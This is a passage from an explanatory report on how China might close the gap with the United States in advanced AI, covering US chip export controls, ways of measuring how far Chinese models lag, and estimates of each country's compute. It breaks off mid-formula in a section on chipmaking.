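# How China could close the gap with the United States in advanced AI

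## What the gap consists of and what the export controls restrict

China and the United States develop nearly all of the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the United States leads. The best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by some months, a lag known as the capability gap. Chinese developers also have far less compute, the computing power available to train and run models. Since October 2022 the US government has tried to limit China's compute through export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods or services to listed countries or buyers. The controls fall mostly on chips and chipmaking machines. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are really aimed at advanced AI and that people should judge them by their effect on compute.

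### Models and compute

A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok as examples, all American. It reports that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the compute behind such models. Because the frontier keeps advancing, a Chinese model that matches last winter's best American model is still behind.

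A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This process repeats trillions of times. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished parameters to answer a request. As a rule of thumb, developers estimate that training compute is about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and that inference compute is about two per parameter for each token the model reads or writes.

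Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If each chip sustains 40 per cent of that, 10,000 H100s can train the model in about five weeks. The trained model then uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token answer, which takes half a second of one chip's time at the same rate. A service that gives a billion such answers a day needs nearly 6,000 chips running round the clock, and models that reason at length or work as agents write far more than 1,000 tokens per task. According to CSIS, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and a single frontier model could need millions by 2030.

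Developers also need compute for experiments. They cannot work out on paper whether a new design, mix of data or training method will help at full size, so they test ideas on small models, try the promising ones on larger models, and discard most of them. A laboratory with less compute tests fewer ideas and finds its mistakes later. This complicates one of CSIS's main claims, that national totals of compute matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory to match an American training run. Concentrating chips may well produce one very good model, but it leaves less compute for serving customers and for the experiments that the next model depends on.

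### Accelerators and how to count them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), whose many small cores carry out the same instruction on many numbers at once. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) describe how Nvidia began adding cores in 2017 that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step. They find that the speed of Nvidia's best chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. At those rates, speed grows about elevenfold in five years, while memory size and bandwidth grow less than threefold.

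The mismatch matters because a fast chip sits idle when data arrives too slowly. To generate one token, the model in the example above must read all 100 billion of its active parameters from memory, or 100 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 reads 3,300 gigabytes a second, so this takes about 30 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about a tenth of a millisecond. Operators use much of the idle capacity by serving many users with each read of the parameters, but memory bandwidth still limits how fast and how cheaply a model runs. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor.

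The 100 gigabytes also exceed the 80 that a standard H100 holds, so the operator has to split the model over several chips, which must then exchange intermediate results for every token. In training, thousands of chips must repeatedly combine the updates each has computed from its share of the text, and slow links delay them all. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) compares the main chips on all these measures. The specifications in the table come from that paper, and the last column shows each chip's speed divided by the H100's.

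| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | Speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 | 80 | 3,300 | 900 | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 2,500 | 288 | 8,000 | 1,800 | 2.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2024) | 752 | 128 | 3,200 | 540 | 0.76 |

Analysts use the same division to convert different chips to a common unit so they can add them up. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. B300-equivalents use the B300 as the reference instead. The H100 and the B300 both run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so their 16-bit figures give the right ratio, 2,500 divided by 989, or about 2.5. One B300 is therefore about 2.5 H100-equivalents, one H100 is about 0.4 B300-equivalents, and a data centre with 100,000 B300s holds about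 250,000 H100-equivalents.

Both units measure only peak speed, so they can understate or overstate how useful a chip is. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China, has fewer working cores than the H100 but fast memory, so its count in H100-equivalents understates its usefulness for running models. Huawei's chips are overstated. The 910C is well balanced on paper and three quarters as fast as the H100, but *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, describes frequent crashes in Huawei's chips, immature software, and developers reluctant to move their models over.

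### The export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It keeps a list of controlled goods and an Entity List of companies to which exporters may not sell such goods without a licence. It sets a licence review policy for each kind of sale, ranging from a presumption of approval to case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. The controls also apply to some goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with American tools or software can need an American licence. BIS applied that rule to Huawei in 2020, a year after putting the company on the Entity List, and this cut Huawei off from its chip manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC.

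In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved from naming companies to controlling a technology for the whole of China. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment and its use in making advanced chips. It also restricted services by requiring Americans to get a licence to support certain Chinese chip plants. Nvidia could no longer freely sell its A100 and H100 chips to China.

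Nvidia had slowed the links on those two chips and legally sold the modified versions as the A800 and H800. In **October 2023**, BIS responded by switching its measure to total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16). A second measure, performance density, relates that score to the chip's area, so that sellers cannot avoid the controls by splitting a powerful design into smaller chips. BIS also required licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate, extended the chip controls to dozens more countries through which chips might pass, and tightened the rules on chipmaking tools.

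According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), the United States imposed new China-wide controls in December 2024 on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and on equipment for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit. BIS also extended its controls over chipmaking tools from other countries and added 140 Chinese and China-linked entities to the Entity List. The strictest limits on tools apply to only 16 named entities, so other Chinese firms have more room to buy them.

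In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy advanced chips without a licence. Most other countries needed licences and faced a cap on the total computing power they could import, to stop China from acquiring computing power through them. Licence applications for China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule would also have controlled the parameters ("weights") of the most advanced closed models. Several governments resented being placed in the middle tier, and American companies complained of the burden. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, which it never enforced. The rule was not formally repealed until November 2026.

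Since then, the United States has both tightened and loosened its controls. BIS required a licence for H20 sales in April 2025, then allowed sales that August in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended that rule within weeks as part of a trade truce, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

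The largest loosening came in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score under 21,000 on total processing performance and have less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, which pairs the H100's processor with better memory, is under both limits. The B300 exceeds both, with a score of at least 40,000 and 8,000 gigabytes a second. An exporter must show that American buyers will not wait longer as a result, ship no more than half as much to China as to American customers, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. How much compute China gains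 also depends on Beijing, which has set up its own approval system for importing these chips.

The US government has also tried controlling models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not readily separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the order a few weeks later. In November 2026 BIS deleted the Diffusion Rule, including its unused control on model weights. The same document introduced licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

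The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does impose penalties. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, over unlicensed shipments of equipment from South Korea to China's leading chip manufacturer. But the agency is small for the job. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports a request for another $215 million for 2027, enough to more than double the enforcement team. BIS also doesn't always write the rules it issues. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text of the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

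### The companies

The Chinese developers include DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that drew worldwide attention with the models it released from late 2024. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, including Kimi K3 of July 2026, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, publishes the Qwen series. All three release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. ByteDance, which created TikTok, and Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, train their own models and are among China's largest buyers of accelerators.

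Huawei, the telecommunications company, designs the Ascend accelerators and coordinates much of the national effort to replace foreign chips. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) manufactures the Ascend chips. In 2025, MERICS described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make 7-nanometre chips, with Huawei taking up to 70 per cent of that capacity. Cambricon and Moore Threads design rival accelerators and compete for the remaining capacity. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) leads the attempt to make HBM in China. It is not on the Entity List, can still buy American tools, and raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange in July 2026. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), another large memory maker, is on the list.

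Most developers, in China as well as abroad, prefer accelerators that Nvidia designs and TSMC manufactures. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and its exports are subject to Dutch controls that only partly match the American ones.

### The routes

China has several ways to narrow the gap, and the controls obstruct some far more than others. Huawei and SMIC can make more accelerators at home with older tools, though the limits on equipment and memory constrain them. Developers can get more out of older and weaker chips, including those that Washington permits. Smugglers can bring in banned chips, and how well the controls stop them depends on enforcement. Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in other countries, which the rules largely did not cover until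 November 2026. They can also train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, called distillation, which none of the rules above covers. China can train, keep and attract more researchers who can do more with a given amount of compute. And Beijing can use its hold on rare earths to press the Netherlands, Japan and other countries to loosen their own controls.

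## How to measure the gap in models and in computing power

Analysts state the capability gap either in test scores or in months. Months are easier to grasp, but nobody can observe them directly, so an analyst has to test the models, put the results on one scale, and look up when an American model first reached a Chinese model's current level. In July 2026, estimates of the same Chinese model's lag ranged from six weeks to six months, depending on the choices made at each step.

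### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually as the percentage a model gets right. Each benchmark is useful for only a short time, because nearly every model fails it at first and nearly every good model passes it a year or two later. In both periods, it can't distinguish between strong models. To address this, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI).

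The method comes from educational testing. Each model has one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The share of tasks a model should get right is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50 per cent. If the slope (a) is 0.2, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 88 per cent and a model ten points below it 12 per cent. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the recorded scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), points out two advantages of this method: the models need not all have taken the same tests, and the index relies much less on hand-picked weights.

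The scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Every other score is an estimate that changes as new results arrive. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 in an early table to 146.5 in a later one, though the model had not changed, so a difference of one or two points means little.

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

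Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how to convert scores into months. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 157.3. That falls between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March). The American frontier therefore passed Kimi K3's level 133 to 161 days, or 4.4 to 5.3 months, before Moonshot's announcement. A straight line between the two scores puts the crossing at about 18 February, a lag of 4.9 months.

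Kimi K3's score is uncertain, and Epoch's 90 per cent interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The first American model to reach the bottom of that range was GPT-5.2 Pro, 7.1 months earlier, and the first to reach the top was GPT-5.5 Pro, 2.8 months earlier. On the best index, then, the gap is about five months, but anything from three to seven is quite possible.

scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap, meaning how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. It has to be forecast for today's best models but can be measured for older ones. The table shows the forward-looking gap in Epoch's scores by pairing each American model that set a new high from September 2024 onward with the first Chinese model to equal it. It leaves out two "Pro" versions that raised the record by less than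 half a point.

| American model | Score | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 142.7 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Jul 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Jul 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 147.1 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
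| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 5.3 |

The GLM models come from Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that also trades as Z.ai. The average lag is 6.4 months, close to Epoch's seven. The lag was longest for the American models of mid-2025 and has been somewhat shorter since, but eight cases with errors of a couple of months each don't establish a trend. The list also includes only American models that a Chinese model has matched. It therefore omits GPT-5.4 Pro, which no Chinese model had equalled by the beginning of August 2026, five months after its release.

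The best American models have since improved. *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra jointly first at 169, 6.5 points above the best model of June and nearly 12 above Kimi K3. The lag would have been about eight months if no Chinese model had improved on Kimi K3 by then, but newer ones may well have. One of them, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model on a version of the index that covers only cybersecurity. Its score of 160 was between those of GPT-5.4 of March and GPT-5.5 of April, and Epoch's researchers put the lag at six to seven months. They also warn that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests.

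### Gaps in per cent

Much of the press coverage instead uses Bloomberg Intelligence's measure, the percentage by which the best Chinese models score below the best American ones. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, this shortfall averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then fell to 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, when GLM-5.2 topped a ranking for agentic coding. By October it was around 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The website *US vs China* quotes Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 as putting the gap at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023.

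These figures are useful to a customer choosing a model for ordinary office work, since they suggest that the choice matters less than it did, but they are a poor guide to how far behind a country is. If two models score 50 and 47 on a test, and two others score 94 and 88, the weaker model in each pair trails by about 6 per cent. But in the second pair the weaker model fails twice as often as the stronger one, and under Epoch's formula the difference in capability is about six times as large as in the first pair. As models approach the top of a test, percentage gaps shrink whether or not the weaker ones are catching up.

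A small percentage difference in scores can also correspond to several months of progress. Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index is about 3 per cent below that of Anthropic's Fable 5, the best American model when Kimi K3 came out. GPT-5's score is about 3 per cent below that of GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released four months later. Because the index has no natural zero, the percentage is meaningful only when compared with the release dates.

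### Kimi K3 and the choice of tests

Kimi K3 made the disagreement public. Until then, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that put China six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* gives the title of his report as "China has caught up in frontier AI".

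Kimi K3, made by Moonshot, was the first Chinese model to lead a ranking of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what a web user sees, The Decoder reports. In this ranking, people compare the work of two models and vote for the better one. Kimi K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 48-point lead means winning about 57 per cent of direct comparisons. Moonshot also published its own results on 35 benchmarks, in which Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

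But Moonshot chose the 35 tests, and scaling01 notes that 24 of them covered vision or agentic work, while none covered cybersecurity, biology or very long texts. They also included hardly any serious mathematics, where Kimi K3 did much worse. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, it solved about 39 per cent, according to The Decoder, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 per cent.

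The same problem affects indices that outsiders compile. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When scaling01 converted that index into months, Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind, or 2.9 on fitted trend lines. Using Epoch's index and a preliminary score of 155.5, scaling01 estimated a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 on trend lines. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese laboratories have lately improved fastest on those.

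The choice of index matters even more for forecasts. If both countries' trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on Epoch's index. Neither projection is strong evidence about whether China will catch up, because each extends a line through a few dozen releases and the result depends mostly on which index is used.

Laboratories can also tune models to public tests without cheating. A developer who knows the popular benchmarks can train a model on similar tasks, then release whichever version scores best. The gains are real on tasks of that kind but smaller elsewhere. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that after correcting for such overperformance, Kimi K3 is roughly what one would have expected from a Chinese model of its size. He adds that its preliminary score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the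 existing Chinese trend line. American laboratories tune their models too, so tuning explains a difference between countries only if Chinese laboratories do it more or rely more on the most publicized tests. Kimi K3's uneven results fit that explanation, but they also fit a company that cared more about coding than about mathematics.

Private tests help tell the two apart. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses both private and public tests. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the best American model ahead on almost all of them. The difference was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, and the models it tested are now several generations old. Still, as with Kimi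 K3, the gap looks wider on tests that a developer could not prepare for.

### Dates, unreleased models and the pace of progress

Even with an agreed index, the measured gap depends on the date. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model on Epoch's index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, whose score an American model had first reached seven months earlier. The next day Kimi K3 took its place, and the first American model to score at least as high was 4.4 months old. Between Chinese releases, the gap grows by a day each day. Headlines tend to follow a release, when the gap is smallest, so an average over a year or more, like Epoch's, is a better guide.

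Release dates are also a poor guide to when a laboratory first had a model. scaling01 reports that Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company offered it to selected partners on 7 April. The general public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, only in June. Dating Mythos from February would add six weeks to the time China needs to match it, but would not change the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3, which is well below Mythos's level. Based on trend lines, scaling01 expected the fastest-improving Chinese laboratories to match Mythos around the end of December 2026, nearly nine months after the April release, and China as a whole to match it in March 2027.

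In July scaling01 also suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, because of legal uncertainty over the models' abilities in areas such as hacking. By October Epoch had scored Fable 5.1 at 166 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, against 162.5 for the best public model of July. If those models, or early versions, existed in July, the public comparison understated the American lead. Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, so only the difference in how long each side delays release matters. American laboratories spend longer on safety testing, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month.

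A given gap in score also amounts to fewer months when the best models improve faster. Kimi K3 trailed Fable 5 by 5.2 points. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, while models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. A gap of 5.2 points amounts to 4.4 months at the faster rate and more than ten months at the slower one. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds that the best score has since risen almost twice as fast as before. A Chinese laboratory can therefore be fewer months behind than in 2023 without being any closer in capability.

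The frontier's rate of progress also varies within a year, so converting points to months is rough. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The estimates differ partly because the frontier rose at about 18 points a year between December and April. Comparing open with closed models is also close to, but not the same as, comparing China with the United States. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba, for one, keeps some of its strongest models closed.

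In late 2026, Chinese models seem to trail American ones by six to eight months in general capability. This estimate is consistent with Epoch's long-run average, the October result in cybersecurity, and the six to nine months that Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution gave in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The lag has been close to zero in some kinds of coding and longer in advanced mathematics.

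### Computing power per developer

Computing power is harder to measure than models, which can be tested publicly. There are millions of chips, and most of their owners don't publish how many they have. Pilz and Khan made the most useful recent estimates in December 2026 for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They estimate that the five leading American developers have on average 1.37 million B300-equivalents each and the five leading Chinese developers 130,000, a ratio of about 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 6 to 18.

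Counting by developer partly addresses CSIS's objection to national totals, but it doesn't show how a company divides its chips between uses or how the ratio affects the speed of research.

The interval is wide partly because the Chinese figure is so small. If the American figure were exactly right, a ratio of 6 would mean the average Chinese developer had about 228,000 B300-equivalents, and a ratio of 18 would mean about 76,000. The difference is about 150,000 units, roughly a ninth of what the average American developer has. A single large data centre that outsiders missed, or credited to the wrong company, could shift the ratio by several points.

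Dividing a recent estimate for the United States by an older one for China would also greatly exaggerate the American lead. The five American developers together have some 17 million H100-equivalents, at about 2.5 for each B300-equivalent. That is close to the total for the leading chip designers worldwide at the end of 2025, which Epoch estimated at about 20 million.

### Where the chips stand and who uses them

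Pilz and Khan also count chips by location and by user. The American lead is about 11 to 1 by location and about 8 to 1 by user. The ratios differ because Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, and those chips count toward China's total only in the second count.

A small amount of renting can produce that change. Suppose 1,100 chips are in the United States and 100 are in China. If Chinese companies rent 33 of the American chips, American users have 1,067 chips and Chinese users have 133, so the ratio drops from 11 to 8. The rental involves only 3 per cent of the American chips but gives Chinese developers a third more chips than they had. If the rented chips are in Malaysia instead, Chinese companies need 37 or 38 for the same effect.

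Both counts are correct. The count by user gives a closer estimate of the computing power Chinese developers can use today to train and run models, so it is more useful for explaining how good those models are. The count by location gives a closer estimate of what they would keep if the US government cut off their access abroad, which the licence rule of November 2026 makes easier. It is also the better count for judging whether the controls on chip sales have worked.

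### Speed or memory

The American lead in Pilz and Khan's estimates falls to about 6 to 1 when computing power is measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. Export controls restricted arithmetic speed first and most tightly, so the chips China could buy legally have slow arithmetic and comparatively fast memory.

The choice of measure matters most for Nvidia's H20, which has about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed but reads 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, more than the H100 does. A B300 does arithmetic 17 times as fast as an H20 but reads memory only twice as fast. A country with 100,000 B300s would therefore lead one with 100,000 H20s by 17 to 1 in arithmetic but by 2 to 1 in memory speed. The choice matters less for Huawei's Ascend 910C, because the B300 is 3.3 times as fast in arithmetic and 2.5 times as fast at reading memory.

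Estimates of China's stock of older chips differ greatly depending on whether they use arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. These equal only 224,000 H100s by arithmetic speed, but 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. IFP notes that the H200 also counts as just one H100 by arithmetic speed, although it has six stacks of better memory and the H100 has five.

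The ratio of about 10 is therefore better for comparing training capacity, and the ratio of 6 is better for comparing capacity to serve customers, which depends more on memory. The distinction is less clear for reasoning models, because much of their training consists of generating long attempts at a problem and scoring them, and generating text uses chips much as serving customers does. As this kind of training grows, comparing speed alone will overstate the American advantage, though by how much depends on how each laboratory uses its chips.

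All these counts take a chip's specifications at face value, which flatters Huawei's. Correcting for that would push the ratio back up.

### Who owns the chips

The gap is largest when measured by who owns the chips. Epoch AI works out who owns the leading chips from company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that this share had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent, a ratio of about 14 to 1 even without counting any other American owner. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, which was a quarter of the world's total and nearly five times as much as all Chinese companies together.

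Chip ownership is a weak guide to how much computing power AI developers can use. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their chips from the big cloud companies, which also rent to banks, retailers and some Chinese firms. Epoch's figure for China includes only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and it leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Each omission makes the figure understate the computing power available to China.

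ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter estimate from 2026, counts computing power that Epoch leaves out. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, adds up every source he can find and reaches 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The 2.8 million is about 14 per cent of the world's 20 million. Adding his categories one at a time explains most of the apparent disagreement with Epoch.

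| What the count includes | China's total (H100-equivalents) | Compared with 20 million worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Legally bought Nvidia and AMD chips, and Huawei's own | 1.16 million | 6% |
| The same, plus chips from other Chinese makers | 1.37 million | 7% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The first row has almost the same scope as Epoch's count and gives almost the same total, so the two sources agree fairly well about the chips that companies report. The rest of the difference comes from smuggled and rented chips, about which much less is known. ChinaTalk's central estimate for smuggling is 452,000 H100-equivalents, while a later report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has a median of 660,000.

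An official Chinese figure provides a rough check. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second.) If that means 16-bit operations, the usual convention, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is between the second and third rows and about where a count of chips inside China should be. If the official statisticians used 8-bit speeds, the total in H100-equivalents would be half as large and would fit none of the rows.

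### Estimating from demand

Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk, started instead with how much computing power China's AI services must be using and worked back to the number of chips. He also arrived at 2.8 million, and the two authors did not share their numbers until both had finished.

He starts with inference, estimating that chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy round the clock. The largest item is business use, at 50,000. He gets that figure by estimating American business use, partly from figures OpenAI has published, and assuming that China's is 40 per cent as large. Some 300 million casual users, who ask a few short questions a day, need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents in total. The least certain item is a combined 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses, which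 leave few public traces.

Chips that serve customers aren't always busy, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. Corvino assumes they work 55 per cent of the time, which raises the estimate from 237,000 to 431,000.

For training, he starts with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds 50 per cent, because he assumes that Chinese laboratories understate what they use. He then estimates how many runs of various sizes the other laboratories, companies and state bodies carry out. Including failed runs and experiments, the total is 298 million H100-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so training needs 128,000 chips. Inference brings the total to about 558,000 chips.

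The last step affects the estimate most. Corvino assumes that only 20 per cent of the chips China has bought are in operation at any time, because many are in transit, in storage, newly installed or waiting for the next training run. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million. At 30 per cent the answer would be 1.9 million, and at 10 per cent 5.6 million. He acknowledges that these percentages come from conversations and from ranges others have proposed.

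That step probably counts some idle time twice, because the figure of 558,000 already allows for quiet nights, spare capacity and training clusters that stand idle for eight months of the year. The average load behind it is about 271,000, made up of 237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training. If the stock were 2.8 million, less than a tenth of China's computing power would be in use on average, which is hard to reconcile with companies smuggling and renting chips because they can't get enough. Dividing the average load, rather than 558,000, by 20 per cent counts idle time only once and gives 1.4 million, half of Corvino's figure.

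The close match between ChinaTalk's two totals is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since a modest change in one assumption would have made them very different. Corvino's work is more useful as a lower bound. Unless he has badly overestimated how much the Chinese use AI, the country needs at least half a million H100-equivalents for the AI activity that can be observed. The chip count is a better guide to the total, and it is uncertain mostly because of the chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

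## Making AI chips at home with older tools

If China lost access to every American chip, whether bought, smuggled or rented, its developers would depend on Chinese-made accelerators. Huawei designs most of these, and SMIC manufactures them without the best machines for printing circuits. SMIC has found a workaround, but it has drawbacks. For now, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's best chips more than the lack of the best printing machines does.

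### Printing a chip

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, and builds the circuit on it layer by layer. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. A scanner shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and a lens shrinks the image onto the film. A chemical washes away the parts of the film that the light has changed, and an etching machine cuts into the material underneath. Other machines fill the cuts with metal or insulation and polish the surface flat. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers, and each must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The scanner prints one rectangle at a time until the wafer is full, and each rectangle can be at most about 850 square millimetres. The factory then saws the wafer into separate pieces, called dies.

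The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern the scanner can print. The smallest pitch, meaning the distance from one line to the next, is

smallest pitch = 2 × k × wavelength / NA

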